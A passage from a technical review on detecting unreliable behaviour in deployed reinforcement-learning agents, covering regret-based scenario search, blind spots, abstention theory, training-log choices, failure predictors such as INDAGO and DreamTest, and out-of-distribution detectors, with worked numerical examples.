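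R(ẽ) ≥ R̂(ẽ) ≥ R̂(e*) − x ≥ R(e*) − x − y

If the measured regret is 40, x is 5 and y is 10, the worst regret lies between 40 and 55. The lower bound holds because a reference policy beat the agent by 40. The upper bound depends on x and y, which nobody knows in practice. Hè and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim that their search algorithm always gets within a given distance of the optimum.

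They summarise the damage as a 43–64% performance loss in each controller, but their detailed results give such percentages for only two of them. Sage lost 63.8% and Park lost 43.5%, compared with 1.7% and 0.3% under normal conditions. For Pensieve, they report the gap on a logarithmic scale as 4.84, against a normal 1.09, which makes it more than 5,000 times the normal gap.

Some of the Pensieve scenarios have little practical relevance. In the most extreme mismatch, Pensieve requested 4,300 kilobits per second and the reference requested 300, on a link that delivered 1 kilobit per second. At that speed, even a four-second chunk at the lowest bitrate takes twenty minutes to download, which is longer than any viewer would wait. Regret excludes conditions in which all policies score equally badly, but it can still be very large when both results are useless.

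The Park failure is more convincing. In the discovered scenarios, Park sent 76.3% of jobs to one slow server, up from 5.6% on normal workloads, even though at least one fast server was idle at 98% of the decisions.

ReGuard then turns the discovered scenarios into run-time rules. Hè and colleagues mark a state as risky if the run's regret exceeds a threshold and the reference does better from that state. Their formula contains only the first condition, which would mark every state in a bad run. Comparing the agent's action with the reference's gives each state one of three labels: back off, push harder, or leave the action alone. A rule-learning program finds combinations of measurements that predict the label, with thresholds taken from normal runs.

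One rule for Pensieve keeps the bitrate below 750 kilobits per second when the buffer and a recent throughput measurement are both among the lowest 10% of normal values, a recent download delay is among the highest 5%, and the next chunk is large. If Pensieve chooses a bitrate outside the permitted range, the system uses the permitted bitrate that Pensieve rates highest. When no rule applies, the system uses Pensieve's choice.

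The first set of rules cut the gaps in the discovered scenarios by 85.0% for Pensieve, 80.0% for Sage and 79.1% for Park. It also reduced the small gaps under normal conditions by 19–36%, whereas retraining the controllers on difficult scenarios made those gaps worse, by a factor of about 15 in Sage's case. Hè and colleagues repeated the search against the protected controllers and relearned the rules from all the evidence so far. After three repetitions the average gap in the scenarios they found was down to 3.8% for Sage and 2.4% for Park. (Park's gap started at 33.5% in this experiment, not at 43.5%.)

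The rules worked less well on some scenarios found by other search methods. On those found by Indago, they removed only 22% of Pensieve's gap and 36% of Park's. The 79–85% reductions therefore apply to the kind of scenario ReGuard had already found, and protection is likely to be weaker elsewhere.

ReGuard is relevant to the choice of definition because its rules don't require unfamiliar input. Several of the Park rules use the 25th percentile of normal values as their threshold, so each condition is regularly met in normal operation. The rules identify combinations of conditions in which this particular controller tends to act badly, which is possible only because the observation includes the buffer, the delays and the server loads.

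### Blind spots

*Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) describes a driving agent that learned in a simulator without emergency vehicles. Because no feature in its input separates an ambulance from a large white car, the agent keeps driving when it should pull over, and more training in the same simulator cannot help.

They define a simulator state s_sim as a blind spot if the agent's action is unacceptable in *at least one* real state that looks like s_sim. In their experiments, an action is acceptable if its value is within δ of the best action's value, which is the same as the action-gap definition.

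Under this definition, one report of an unacceptable action proves that a state is a blind spot, but even a thousand reports of acceptable actions can't prove that it isn't, because the next white vehicle may be an ambulance.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues collect feedback from an expert who can see the real state to find blind spots. The expert either corrects the agent while it acts or demonstrates the task. Demonstrations are harder to interpret because the expert and the agent may choose different but acceptable actions. A classifier then learns which states are probably blind spots, and the agent can ask for help in those states. In two simple games, the classifier predicted blind spots better than the baseline methods. The method assumes that blind spots correlate with something the agent can observe, such as a vehicle's size or colour.

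Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2020) warn in *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer* that an agent with an incomplete picture of the world may be confident in states where it is wrong, so its uncertainty estimates mislead there. An ensemble would not obviously do better, because all its members receive the same incomplete picture.

### Why identical histories set a limit

One limit applies to every method. Suppose environments A and B can both produce the history h but require opposite actions. The policy outputs the same π(h) in both, so its action is right in one, say A, and wrong in B. Let p be the probability of A given h, and 1 − p the probability of B.

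A reliability rule also receives the same input in both cases. If it returns "reliable", it is wrong whenever the environment is B, which has probability 1 − p. If it returns "unreliable", it is wrong with probability p. A rule that chooses at random, returning "unreliable" with probability u, has an error of up + (1 − u)(1 − p). This is a weighted average of the other two errors, so it cannot be below the smaller one. Every rule therefore satisfies:

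error given h ≥ min(p, 1 − p)

Access to the training data doesn't change this, since the data are the same whether the agent is now in A or B. They can only help the rule estimate p.

If 20 of every 1,000 large white vehicles are ambulances, any rule that receives only the agent's input will mislabel at least 2% of these encounters. Always trusting the agent achieves that minimum, so the error rate is a poor measure of safety. Suppose the penalty is 100 for driving past an ambulance and 1 for pulling over for an ordinary car. Always trusting the agent then has an average penalty of 2 per encounter, while always pulling over has an average penalty of 0.98, even though it is wrong 98% of the time.

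The proof applies to one step and one set of inputs. A rule that also used a microphone might detect the siren. On clear ice, the robot's history differs from that of a robot on dry ground after its first short slide. Slowing down at places like this corner would give the two histories more time to diverge.

### What theory can guarantee

If the inputs contain enough information, there are some guarantees about when a learning program can either answer correctly or decline to answer. All of them rest on assumptions that are hard to meet for a deployed agent.

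*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) introduced the KWIK framework with reinforcement learning in mind. *Exploring compact reinforcement-learning representations with linear regression* (2012) describes the procedure, in which the learner receives an input at each step and must return either an accurate prediction or "I don't know". After an "I don't know", it sees the true answer, possibly with some noise. The aim is to keep the number of "I don't know" answers within a fixed limit.

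Estimating how often a biased coin lands heads is the simplest case in *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015). The learner declines to predict for the first T flips, then predicts the observed frequency. By Hoeffding's inequality, T = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) flips are enough to come within ε of the true frequency with probability 1 − δ. For an accuracy of 0.05 and a confidence of 95%, that is 738 flips. The bound on how many times the learner declines is much larger for fitting a linear function of n variables to noisy data. It grows roughly as n³/ε⁴, so halving the permitted error multiplies it by about 16.

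If the program that learns how an environment behaves has this property, one can build an agent around it that, with high probability, takes only a limited number of suboptimal actions. The agent explores wherever the program returns "I don't know". The delivery robot should do the opposite and avoid exploring ground it doesn't understand unless it is supervised. *Reliable prediction* describes a safer use, in which a program predicts a human's answers where it can do so reliably and collects more training data where it cannot. This still requires a human to supply the answers.

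KWIK is also very strict. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) treats it as the extreme case in which the penalty is infinite for a wrong answer and finite for declining. Even simple problems then become impossible. Suppose the robot can handle slopes up to some unknown maximum angle, and it knows that it can manage 5 degrees and can't manage 9. It has to decline at 7. Whatever it then learns about 7 degrees, some slopes remain undecided, and an unlucky sequence of hills could keep it declining forever.

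Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, allow a few errors and get a guarantee that holds for inputs from any distribution. Their learner receives n labelled training examples and n unlabelled examples from deployment. It returns a classifier and a region in which to use it, and rejects every input outside that region. They assume that the correct labelling function is the same in training and deployment, and that it belongs to a known class of limited complexity. They measure complexity by the VC dimension d, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way.

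The algorithm is a strict relative of ensemble disagreement:

1. Train a classifier on the labelled examples.
2. Search the class for a rival that agrees with it on all the training data but disagrees on many of the deployment examples.
3. Reject every input on which the two disagree.
4. Repeat until no such rival remains.

This works because the correct function is in the class and fits the training data. If the classifier were wrong on many of the accepted deployment examples, the correct function would be a rival, and the search would not have stopped. This argument doesn't apply to an ordinary ensemble, because five networks trained from random starting points may all miss the correct function.

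With probability 1 − δ, the share of deployment inputs that the learner accepts and gets wrong is at most 2ε*, and the share of *training-like* inputs that it rejects is at most ε*, where

ε* = √(8d ln(2n) / n) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n

For a VC dimension of d = 10, a million examples of each kind and 95% confidence, this bound permits errors on 6.8% of deployment inputs and needless rejections of 3.4% of training-like ones. With ten thousand examples of each kind, the permitted error rate is 57%, which is too high to be useful. Large neural networks have a VC dimension far above 10. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that, for some classes, no algorithm can improve on the √(d/n) rate by more than constant and logarithmic factors.

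The theorem puts no fixed limit on the share of deployment inputs that the learner rejects, and it shouldn't, because rejecting everything may be the right response if deployment has nothing in common with training. But Goldwasser and colleagues show that the rejection rate in deployment exceeds the rate on training-like inputs by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. This bound can be quite loose, and they also derive a tighter one.

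The need for a batch of deployment examples is a serious obstacle at run time, because the robot has to act on each picture before a batch is available. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the batch is essential, because without it an adversary could find one mistake and repeat it indefinitely. Clear ice also breaks the assumption that the labelling function does not change, since the same picture now calls for a different action.

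A forecast can replace the batch. Suppose the developers know how probable each observation x was in training, μ_train(x), and can predict how probable it is at the next step of deployment, μ_test(x). Trusting the agent on x has an unknown cost c(x), which is never negative and averages at most 1 over the training distribution. The rule trusts the agent with probability

m(x) = min(1, b × μ_train(x) / μ_test(x))

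for some budget b. Since m(x)μ_test(x) is never more than b × μ_train(x), the average cost of trusting the agent in deployment satisfies

Σ μ_test(x) m(x) c(x) ≤ b × Σ μ_train(x) c(x) ≤ b

This holds however the costs are distributed. Suppose 1% of the robot's training scenes were snowy, but the forecast for tomorrow is 50%. Snowy scenes could cost as much as 100 each without pushing the training average above 1, and an unsupervised agent would then cost an average of 50 per step tomorrow. With b = 2, the rule always trusts the agent on dry pavement but trusts it in only 4% of snowy scenes, which keeps the agent's average cost per step to at most 2. Handovers are also a burden, and the robot would now make them in 48% of all scenes. A greater burden justifies a larger b.

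This rule depends on an accurate forecast, and it still sometimes lets the agent act in scenes where that may be a serious mistake. Irrelevant details can also make the rule useless. If the observation includes the date, every deployment observation has a training probability of zero, so the robot never moves. The calculation also treats future scenes as fixed, although the robot's own steering partly determines which scenes it meets.

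## What the rule needs to know about training

Rotman and colleagues give the reliability rule access to the agent's training data. In practice, developers often have to decide what to save from training before anyone has chosen a signal, and the people who build the rule may not have trained the agent.

*A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three levels of access. White-box testers have the agent's internals and its training dataset, data-box testers have only the dataset, and black-box testers have neither. The paper argues that testers often have the dataset but not the internals, whereas *SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) says they usually lack both. Each claim is probably true of some testers. A company that trains its own delivery robot has both the internals and the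 dataset, but its customers may get a program they can't inspect. A firm that builds an agent on someone else's language model may never learn what the model was trained on.

The *SMARLA* paper also counts Q-values, the agent's estimates of the return from each action, as black-box information. This is a loose use of the term, since a sealed product might not reveal Q-values and some policies never compute them.

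### What to save

| Kept from training | Signal it makes possible | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | How unfamiliar the latest observation or window is | Most of the storage; no check on whether actions had their usual effects |
| Observation, action and next observation | The error of a dynamics model, which predicts the next observation | Little extra storage, but the steps have to stay in order |
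| Rewards | Estimates of the return from here on | The deployed agent may receive no reward to compare with them |
| Outcomes of episodes | The predicted chance of failure | Tiny files, but failures may be rare and their labels go out of date |
| Network weights and activations | How far a new input lies from old ones inside the agent's own network | White-box access; every new version of the agent needs new activations |
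| The means to retrain from new random starts | Disagreement within an ensemble | The code, the simulator or data, and computing time (roughly 20 to 40 hours in the 2020 streaming study) |

*Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023) includes a driving agent that trained for a million steps and received a colour image of 160 by 120 pixels at each one. In a log of its training, the uncompressed images take up 57.6 gigabytes at one byte per colour value. The two action values per step add about 8 megabytes, the rewards 4 megabytes, and the outcomes of all 11,274 episodes about 11 kilobytes. Developers who keep the images in order can therefore keep the rest of the log in very little extra space, so discarding the actions to save space isn't worthwhile.

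### Early exploration and final rollouts

A training log mixes data from many versions of the agent. Early versions act more or less at random, and only the last one goes into deployment. A small maze shows why this matters:

```
L  E  R
L  #  R
L  S  R  D  D
```

The agent starts at S and has to reach the exit at E. The # is a pillar, the two D squares are a dead end, and both routes around the pillar take four moves. Suppose the agent moves at random for its first 100 runs, then follows the left-hand route for the next 900. The developers then place the trained agent on each square and watch what it does.

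| Squares | Visits per square, first 100 runs | Visits per square, last 900 runs | Finished agent, placed there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left (L) | 200 | 900 | Reaches the exit |
| Right (R) | 200 | 0 | Reaches the exit |
| Dead end (D) | 200 | 0 | Keeps walking into the wall |

A detector fitted to the whole log treats the dead end as familiar and doesn't flag it, even though the agent gets stuck there. Fitting the detector to the last 900 runs makes it flag the dead end, but it then also flags the right-hand route, where the agent performs well. Giving more weight to one part of the log can't solve this, because the R and D squares have the same visit counts in both parts. Only the last column distinguishes them, and the developers had to run the finished agent from those squares to fill it in.

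Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, would call the left-hand squares on-policy, because the agent reaches them by following its own policy. The R and D squares are off-policy, meaning that a different policy could reach them. Witty and colleagues tested agents on Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, by having them take over games that people or other agents had begun, or by making them take random moves first. They also created positions that normal play could never reach. In one example, filling in a single line segment before the game started cut the agent's reward by an order of magnitude, even though the agent had less left to do.

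The agent consistently overestimated the value of off-policy and unreachable states, while its errors in ordinary play were small and roughly centred on zero. Saved rewards and a value function therefore cannot replace running the agent. Saved activations look more promising, because the agent's performance fell as the distance from training states, measured in the last layer of its network, grew.

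Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, ran a similar test on simulated robots. One trained agent controlled the robot for a while, then handed it to another agent that had learned the same task separately. They used handover points from the first agent's successful runs, so the situations were recoverable. Among agents trained with a common algorithm called PPO, the results depended heavily on the robot:

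| Robot | Failures if the first agent continues | Failures after a handover |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid (two legs) | 3.9% | 81.6% |
| Ant (four legs) | 1.0% | 3.5% |

A two-dimensional map of the visited states showed almost no overlap between agents in any of the environments tested. A detector fitted to one agent's final rollouts would therefore probably flag most handovers on both Humanoid and Ant. About four in five of those alarms would be justified on Humanoid, but fewer than one in twenty would be on Ant.

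Value estimates have a similar problem. For Humanoid agents trained with another algorithm, SAC, the average estimate was 590 in states the agents reached themselves. After a handover from other SAC agents, it was 305 where the new agent coped and 103 where it failed. The estimates help distinguish these two outcomes, but a threshold based only on an agent's own runs might be just below 590 and flag both.

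These states came from other agents, so they are only indirect evidence about an agent's own early training. A remedy that Lan and colleagues tried is more directly relevant. They restarted SAC agents from their own old states during training, which reduced failures after handovers by a factor of more than three in most settings. An agent seems to benefit much less from passing through a state once than from practising from it later.

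### Separate data for the threshold

Suppose the delivery robot's detector stores 10,000 training observations and scores a new one by its distance from the nearest stored one. If the developers also use those 10,000 observations to set the alarm threshold, each is its own nearest neighbour, so every distance is 0 and the threshold is too. On the first ordinary day, almost every observation will raise an alarm.

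The mistake is harder to spot with a fitted model. A dynamics model that has learned the quirks of its training runs might mispredict the robot's position by 1 centimetre on those runs but by 3 centimetres on new ones. If the training runs came from the laboratory, a threshold of 2 centimetres would seem high enough there but would trigger constantly on the street.

Setting the threshold requires a calibration set of normal rollouts that were not used to fit the detector. Developers should set aside whole rollouts, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical and a random selection of frames would put near-copies in both the fitting and calibration sets. The rollouts should also come from the finished agent, without the random actions it took to explore, because false alarms will matter on runs of that kind. The number of rollouts needed depends on the alarm rule. Testing the complete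 rule requires another separate set, because the threshold was chosen to fit the calibration runs.

### What summaries lose

Summary statistics can hide gaps in the training data, though developers may want to save only these when recordings are large or show people's faces. Suppose half the pavements in training sloped up at 5 degrees and half sloped down at 5 degrees. The mean slope is 0 and the standard deviation is 5, so a detector that uses only these two numbers will rate level ground as perfectly typical, although the robot has never been on any. Developers also cannot later remove the early exploration from an average that covers the whole log.

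SMARLA, a monitor that predicts safety violations while an agent is running, uses a more elaborate summary. It divides each action's Q-value by a bucket size d, rounds up, and treats all states with the same results as one "abstract state". For a simulated car that has to climb out of a valley, Zolfagharian and colleagues set d to 5. Suppose the Q-values for two of the car's actions are −42 and −44 in one state and −44 and −42 in another, and any other Q-values match. Dividing these four values by 5 and rounding up gives −8 each time, so both states fall into the same abstract state even though the agent may prefer a different action in each.

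SMARLA then records only whether each abstract state has occurred so far in the run, so the record could be the same whether the agent brakes before or after changing lanes. Zolfagharian and colleagues acknowledge that losing the order might be a weakness, but the monitor has much less to learn. In a task where the agent balances a pole on a cart, abstraction reduced 424,962 states to 1,659, which helps because only 215 of the 2,200 training runs contain a violation.

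### Learning from recorded failures

A good agent rarely fails, so its own runs may contain too few failures to train a predictor. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues tested a humanoid agent that had trained for 300,000 episodes and failed about once in 110,000. They therefore trained the predictor on failures by earlier versions of the agent, which were already in the training log. The predictor's inputs were the starting conditions, the training iteration and the amount of random exploration at the time. When they used this predictor to rank starting conditions, they found a failure after a median of 33 episodes, compared with about 110,000 for random testing.

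The method assumes that earlier agents' failures are related to the final agent's. Uesato and colleagues illustrate this with a failure probability that factorises as g(x)h(θ), where x describes the starting conditions and θ the version of the agent. A predictor that gets g right and h wrong still ranks the starting conditions correctly. But if it overestimates h tenfold, it predicts a 10% risk when the true risk is 1%. This error is harmless when choosing what to test next, but serious for an alarm set to sound at 5%.

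Biagiola and Tonella developed the idea into a tool called INDAGO. Each training example is a configuration, the list of numbers that sets up an episode, and a pass or fail label. In their parking task, the configuration contains the target space, the occupied spaces, and the car's starting position and heading. INDAGO trains a small neural network on these examples, then alters configurations step by step to raise the predicted chance of failure. It simulates only the configurations with the highest predicted chance. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025), an extension of INDAGO, also searches for configurations that differ from one another, but it still predicts failure from the configuration.

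INDAGO discards the earliest part of the log, because an agent that acts at random fails almost regardless of the configuration. The best networks dropped the first 50% of episodes for parking, 10% for a walking humanoid and 30% for driving. Their accuracy on held-out examples from the log was modest:

| Task | Predicted failures that were real (precision) | Real failures found (recall) |
|---|---|---|
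| Parking | 24% | 17% |
| Humanoid | 62% | 48% |
| Driving | 25% | 12% |

Biagiola and Tonella trained 360 networks per task, with different settings and random starts. Their description suggests that they used the same held-out examples to choose the best network and to report its accuracy. If so, the accuracy figures are somewhat inflated.

Even so, the predictions were good enough to guide a search. Out of 100 configurations, the most productive version of INDAGO found 27 failures in parking, 4 for the humanoid and 42 in driving, while random testing found about 1 in each. The agents could learn to handle all of the failing configurations with some extra training, so the failures were avoidable. The same parking network would make a poor run-time alarm, because about three in four of its alarms would be false and it would miss five in six failures.

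### How DreamTest uses the whole log

INDAGO ignores everything that happens between the start and end of an episode. DreamTest, the system in Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), *DREAMTEST*, also uses the observations, actions and rewards from each step. From these it learns a world model, a network that can simulate an episode without running the simulator or the agent. To score a configuration, it proceeds as follows:

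1. A network turns the configuration into a hidden state, a list of numbers that represents the situation at the start.
2. An action model, trained to imitate the actions in the log, predicts what the agent will do.
3. The world model uses that action and the configuration to update the hidden state, with some random variation.
4. Two further networks predict the probability that the episode ends at this step and a failure score in case it does.
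5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the episode has almost certainly ended or reaches a time limit.

The score of one imagined episode is

s = Σ P(episode ends at step t) × (failure score at step t)

Suppose an imagined parking attempt has a 10% chance of ending at the first step, 45% at the second and 45% at the third, with failure scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 at those steps. Its weighted score is 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.045 = 0.225. DreamTest averages this score over several imagined episodes.

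On the same three kinds of task as INDAGO, Xu and colleagues compared DreamTest with five predictors that use only configurations. They also built five out-of-distribution test sets. Besides AUROC, they report the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC), which summarises how well the ranking finds failures without false alarms. Random ranking gives an AUPRC equal to the failure rate. In the table, "best other" means the best of the five other predictors on that measure.

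| Test set | AUPRC, DreamTest | AUPRC, best other | AUROC, DreamTest | AUROC, best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 0.120 | 0.061 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Parking, unseen target spaces | 0.067 | 0.058 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Parking, more extreme starting positions | 0.203 | 0.083 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Humanoid | 0.198 | 0.177 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Humanoid, top 20% of torso-height deviations | 0.298 | 0.231 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
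| Humanoid, top 5% of torso-height deviations | 0.327 | 0.303 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Driving | 0.422 | 0.304 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Driving, top 20% of road curvature | 0.475 | 0.329 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

DreamTest has the highest AUPRC on every set, but its lead over the closest rival is not statistically significant on ordinary Humanoid configurations, the 5% Humanoid set or the unseen parking spaces. Its headline gain of 97% on ordinary parking is a rise from 0.061 to 0.120, which is low in absolute terms, although only 1.4% of those configurations fail. A higher AUPRC on an unfamiliar set may only mean that failures are more common there. AUROC is easier to compare across sets, and it fell on all five unfamiliar sets, including from 0.82 to 0.63 for unseen parking spaces. DreamTest therefore works on some kinds of novelty, but it was not much better than chance at ranking episodes whose target never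 appeared in its log.

To test whether saving every step is worthwhile, Xu and colleagues removed the imagined episode but kept the trained world model's representation of the configuration. AUPRC on the log's own labels fell from 0.393 to 0.177 in driving and from 0.156 to 0.121 in parking. It barely changed on Humanoid, probably because the starting posture largely determines whether the robot falls. The record of each step is therefore most useful when failure depends on what happens during the episode, as it would for a delivery robot.

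### When labels go stale

A label in the training log describes the agent at that point in training. Xu and colleagues re-ran held-out configurations with the final agent and compared the outcomes:

| Task | Configurations re-run | Fail to pass | Pass to fail | Failure rate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 4,547 | 71 | 20 | 2.6% → 1.4% |
| Humanoid | 10,658 | 439 | 406 | 7.0% → 6.6% |
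| Driving | 5,162 | 227 | 291 | 11.5% → 12.8% |

Failure labels are rare, and a failure predictor needs them most, but they are also the least dependable. Only 2% of the parking labels changed, but the log contained only about 118 failures among these configurations, so roughly 60% of the recorded failures had become passes. The share was similar for Humanoid and nearly 40% for driving.

Learning explains only part of this. If the agents were only improving, most changes would be from fail to pass, but on Humanoid changes from pass to fail are about as common. Biagiola and Tonella note that their humanoid and driving simulators are not deterministic, so a borderline configuration can pass once and fail the next time. In their search experiments, they ran each such configuration ten times and counted it as a failure only if the agent failed more than half of the runs.

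Dropping early episodes removes the worst labels, and including the training iteration as an input lets the predictor learn how the risk changes during training. Re-running configurations with the finished agent is more reliable but takes simulator time, and the result of a single re-run still depends partly on chance.

### From the start of a run to the middle

INDAGO and DreamTest use an episode's configuration to predict, before it starts, whether it will fail. They are used to choose tests, and running those tests in the simulator corrects wrong predictions. The delivery robot's rule has to work during the run, and a list of numbers can't fully describe the street in advance.

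To build SMARLA, Zolfagharian and colleagues ran the trained agent from different starting states and labelled each run safe or unsafe. They then trained a random forest (a collection of decision trees) on the abstract states in each run. During a new run, the forest updates the predicted chance of a safety violation at every step. The researchers report that, in three simulated tasks, it predicted violations accurately by about halfway through a run, with few false alarms.

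There are two reasons to be cautious about using SMARLA in unfamiliar conditions. First, its forest trains on complete runs but has to make predictions from incomplete ones, whose early records contain few abstract states. Training it on partial runs as well would be an obvious remedy. Second, SMARLA ignores any state that matches none of the abstract states from training. Zolfagharian and colleagues also considered stopping the agent in such states, but found that they were few and that predictions usually remained correct without them. In an environment that differs from training, however, these states could be the best warning available.

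DreamTest's world model could probably work during a run too, although Xu and colleagues did not test this. During training, it infers its hidden state from recorded observations and actions. At run time, it could infer that state from the robot's actual history and then predict the rest of the run. The robot's proposed action should replace the first predicted one, and the real policy could supply the later ones, which Xu and colleagues suggest as future work. The score would also need its own calibration runs, because Xu and colleagues deliberately trained the model on extra failures and use its output only as a ranking. The method may be fast enough, at about a millisecond per configuration for each model, but that is an average over large batches on a graphics processor.

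A world model trained on summer runs would predict normal progress on clear ice and give a low failure score, so the error in its prediction of the next camera image would be a more useful warning than that score.

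## Scoring how unfamiliar the observations and transitions are

The signals in this section measure how unfamiliar the observations and transitions are, without using the agent's value estimates or action probabilities. They range from a formula that runs in under a microsecond to networks that simulate many steps ahead. Simpler signals need only the observations from training, while using the error in a predicted camera image as a warning requires a good model of how the world responds to the robot.

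### Distance and density

Suppose the delivery robot measures its motor current and wheel speed, which normally rise together. After rescaling, each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. If both readings are +2, the robot is probably just driving fast. If the current is +2 and the speed is −2, something may be blocking a wheel. Checking each sensor separately gives the same result in both cases, because every reading is two standard deviations from its mean.

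The Mahalanobis distance takes the correlation into account. With μ as the mean of the training observations and Σ as their covariance matrix, which records how each variable varies alone and with the others, the score of an observation x is

D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

For the two rescaled sensors, D² = (x₁² − 1.8x₁x₂ + x₂²) / 0.19. The fast robot scores 2.05 and the blocked one scores 8.94.

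This distance assumes that normal observations form a single cloud around the mean, so it still gives level ground the lowest possible score if the robot trained only on 5-degree slopes up and down. A kernel density estimate avoids this by placing a small bump K on each of the n training observations and adding them up:

p̂(x) = (1/n) Σ K(x − x_i), with −ln p̂(x) as the score

With bell-shaped bumps one degree wide, a 5-degree slope scores 1.6 and level ground scores 13.4.

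Density estimates become less useful as the number of variables grows. Dividing each variable's range into ten parts gives 100 cells to fill with examples for two variables, and 10⁴⁵ for 45 variables. When Mittag and colleagues compared fifteen detectors on six simulated tasks, the density estimate beat the Mahalanobis distance only on the two tasks with the fewest variables.

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an observation into a few numbers and then reconstructs the observation from them. The score is the squared difference between the original and the reconstruction, on the assumption that a network trained on normal observations will reconstruct abnormal ones badly. In describing the OOD-RL-Bench test suite, Mittag and colleagues warn that a flexible autoencoder can sometimes reconstruct abnormal inputs well, and they advise against reading the reconstruction error as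 a probability.

If these detectors receive only the latest observation, they cannot detect a fault that leaves each observation plausible. Mittag and colleagues took recorded runs of a simulated lunar lander and replaced each observation with one from up to ten steps earlier. The distance, the density estimate and the autoencoder all had an AUROC of 0.50 or 0.51, which is chance level, as expected, because the delayed readings all came from normal flights.

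### Features of a time window

A smudge on a camera lens causes a series of related errors, which may be easier to detect in ten consecutive readings than in one. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* introduced a detector called DEXTER for such cases. For each observed variable, DEXTER computes 794 features of the last ten values, such as the number of peaks, the dependence of each value on earlier ones, and the strength of different frequencies. A separate isolation forest scores each variable's features, and DEXTER averages the scores. The one-class support vector machine in the streaming study was a simpler detector of the same kind.

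An isolation forest is a collection of trees that split the training examples. Each split uses a randomly chosen feature and a random value between that feature's minimum and maximum. If the values are 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 5.0, the first split has a 92.5% chance of falling between 1.3 and 5.0 and isolating the 5.0. Unusual examples therefore tend to end up alone after few splits. A new window gets a high score if it reaches the end of a branch after few splits in most trees.

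The forest can detect that a feature is extreme but not how extreme it is, because it chooses splits only within the range of the training values. If the largest training value of a feature is 5, every split on that feature lies at or below 5, so new values of 6 and 600 take the same path through every tree.

This may matter for severe faults. DEXTER's AUROC was lower for the severe version of a fault than for the minor one in nine of ten comparisons on two simulated tasks, with faults such as altered forces or body masses. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection* attributes this to the time DEXTER needs to collect a window. The ceiling could explain why severe faults score no higher than minor ones, but not why they score lower.

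DEXTER is also slow. Mittag and colleagues measured between 4 and 117 milliseconds per step, depending mainly on the number of variables. The upper end is too slow for a robot that makes ten decisions a second.

Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, replaced the 794 features with two and kept the isolation forests. One feature is the mean of the window. The other is a kernel similarity, which measures how close the latest value is to the rest of the window:

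k = s × exp(−d/σ²), where d = Σ (x_latest − x_i)²

The constants s and σ set the scale, and the developers need additional runs to tune σ. The abstract describes an episode mean and a similarity to a summary of the training data, but the paper's algorithm computes both features from the last ten readings.

Aljaafari and colleagues report that DEEDEE needs about 600 times less computation than DEXTER and is about 5% more accurate. The measured training times were 2.17 seconds for DEEDEE and 20 minutes for DEXTER, a factor of about 550. The 5% is an average gain of five points of AUROC on correlated noise in the observations. When the noise affected the environment's state, the gain was about nine points. For altered forces, actions and body masses, however, DEEDEE was on average one to three points worse than DEXTER, a range that reflects two conflicting sets of published figures for DEXTER.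 DEEDEE is still a good trade-off because it needs so much less computation.

Aljaafari and colleagues leave open why DEEDEE can detect correlated noise without a feature that measures correlation. A short calculation suggests that correlation considerably changes how both the mean and d behave, even though each reading on its own is as plausible as before. In these experiments the noise is present from the start, and the fault is that each noise value starts to depend on earlier ones. Suppose the noise always has a standard deviation of 1, but the correlation between neighbouring values rises from 0 to 0.95. The standard deviation of the mean of ten values then rises from 0.32 to 0.92, because positive and negative errors cancel less. The average of d drops from 18 to about 4, because neighbouring values are now similar.

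Both detectors use a separate forest for each variable, so they have trouble with faults that involve several variables. Neither checks whether the current is consistent with the wheel speed, for example, so the blocked wheel could go unnoticed. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection* contains no test with noise correlated across variables. Averaging the forests' scores also dilutes a fault in a single sensor. If one forest's score rises by 0.4, the average rises by 0.1 with four variables but by only 0.01 with forty. Aljaafari and colleagues recognise this risk and recommend tests with more variables.

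Neither detector uses the robot's commands, so slipping on ice can produce the same score as a decision to slow down.

### Predicting the next reading

Consider a cart on a track. In training, a push to the right moved it by 1 unit, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The cart is now at position 5, the agent pushes it to the right, and the next reading is 5 again. The cart passed through position 5 in nearly every training run, so the reading is entirely familiar. But a dynamics model predicted 6. The error relative to the normal variation is

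z = |observed change − predicted change| / σ = |0 − 1| / 0.1 = 10

If the model is right, a prediction error of ten standard deviations is practically impossible by chance, so something must be wrong with the cart, track, motor or sensor, though the score does not identify which.

The model needs the agent's action as an input. Suppose the agent pushes the cart half the time and otherwise leaves it alone. A model trained without the actions predicts that the position changes by 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.51, so a cart that stays put is only about one standard deviation from the prediction. If the agent always pushes at position 5, however, the position already determines the action. Mittag and colleagues give this as a reason why including the actions improved detection only slightly in their tests, where the policies nearly always chose the same action in the same state.

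The model should also receive the command rather than a report of what the motor did. If its input records that a stuck motor did not push, the model will correctly predict that the cart stays at 5, and the score will not show the fault. Mittag and colleagues gave their detectors the commanded action for this reason.

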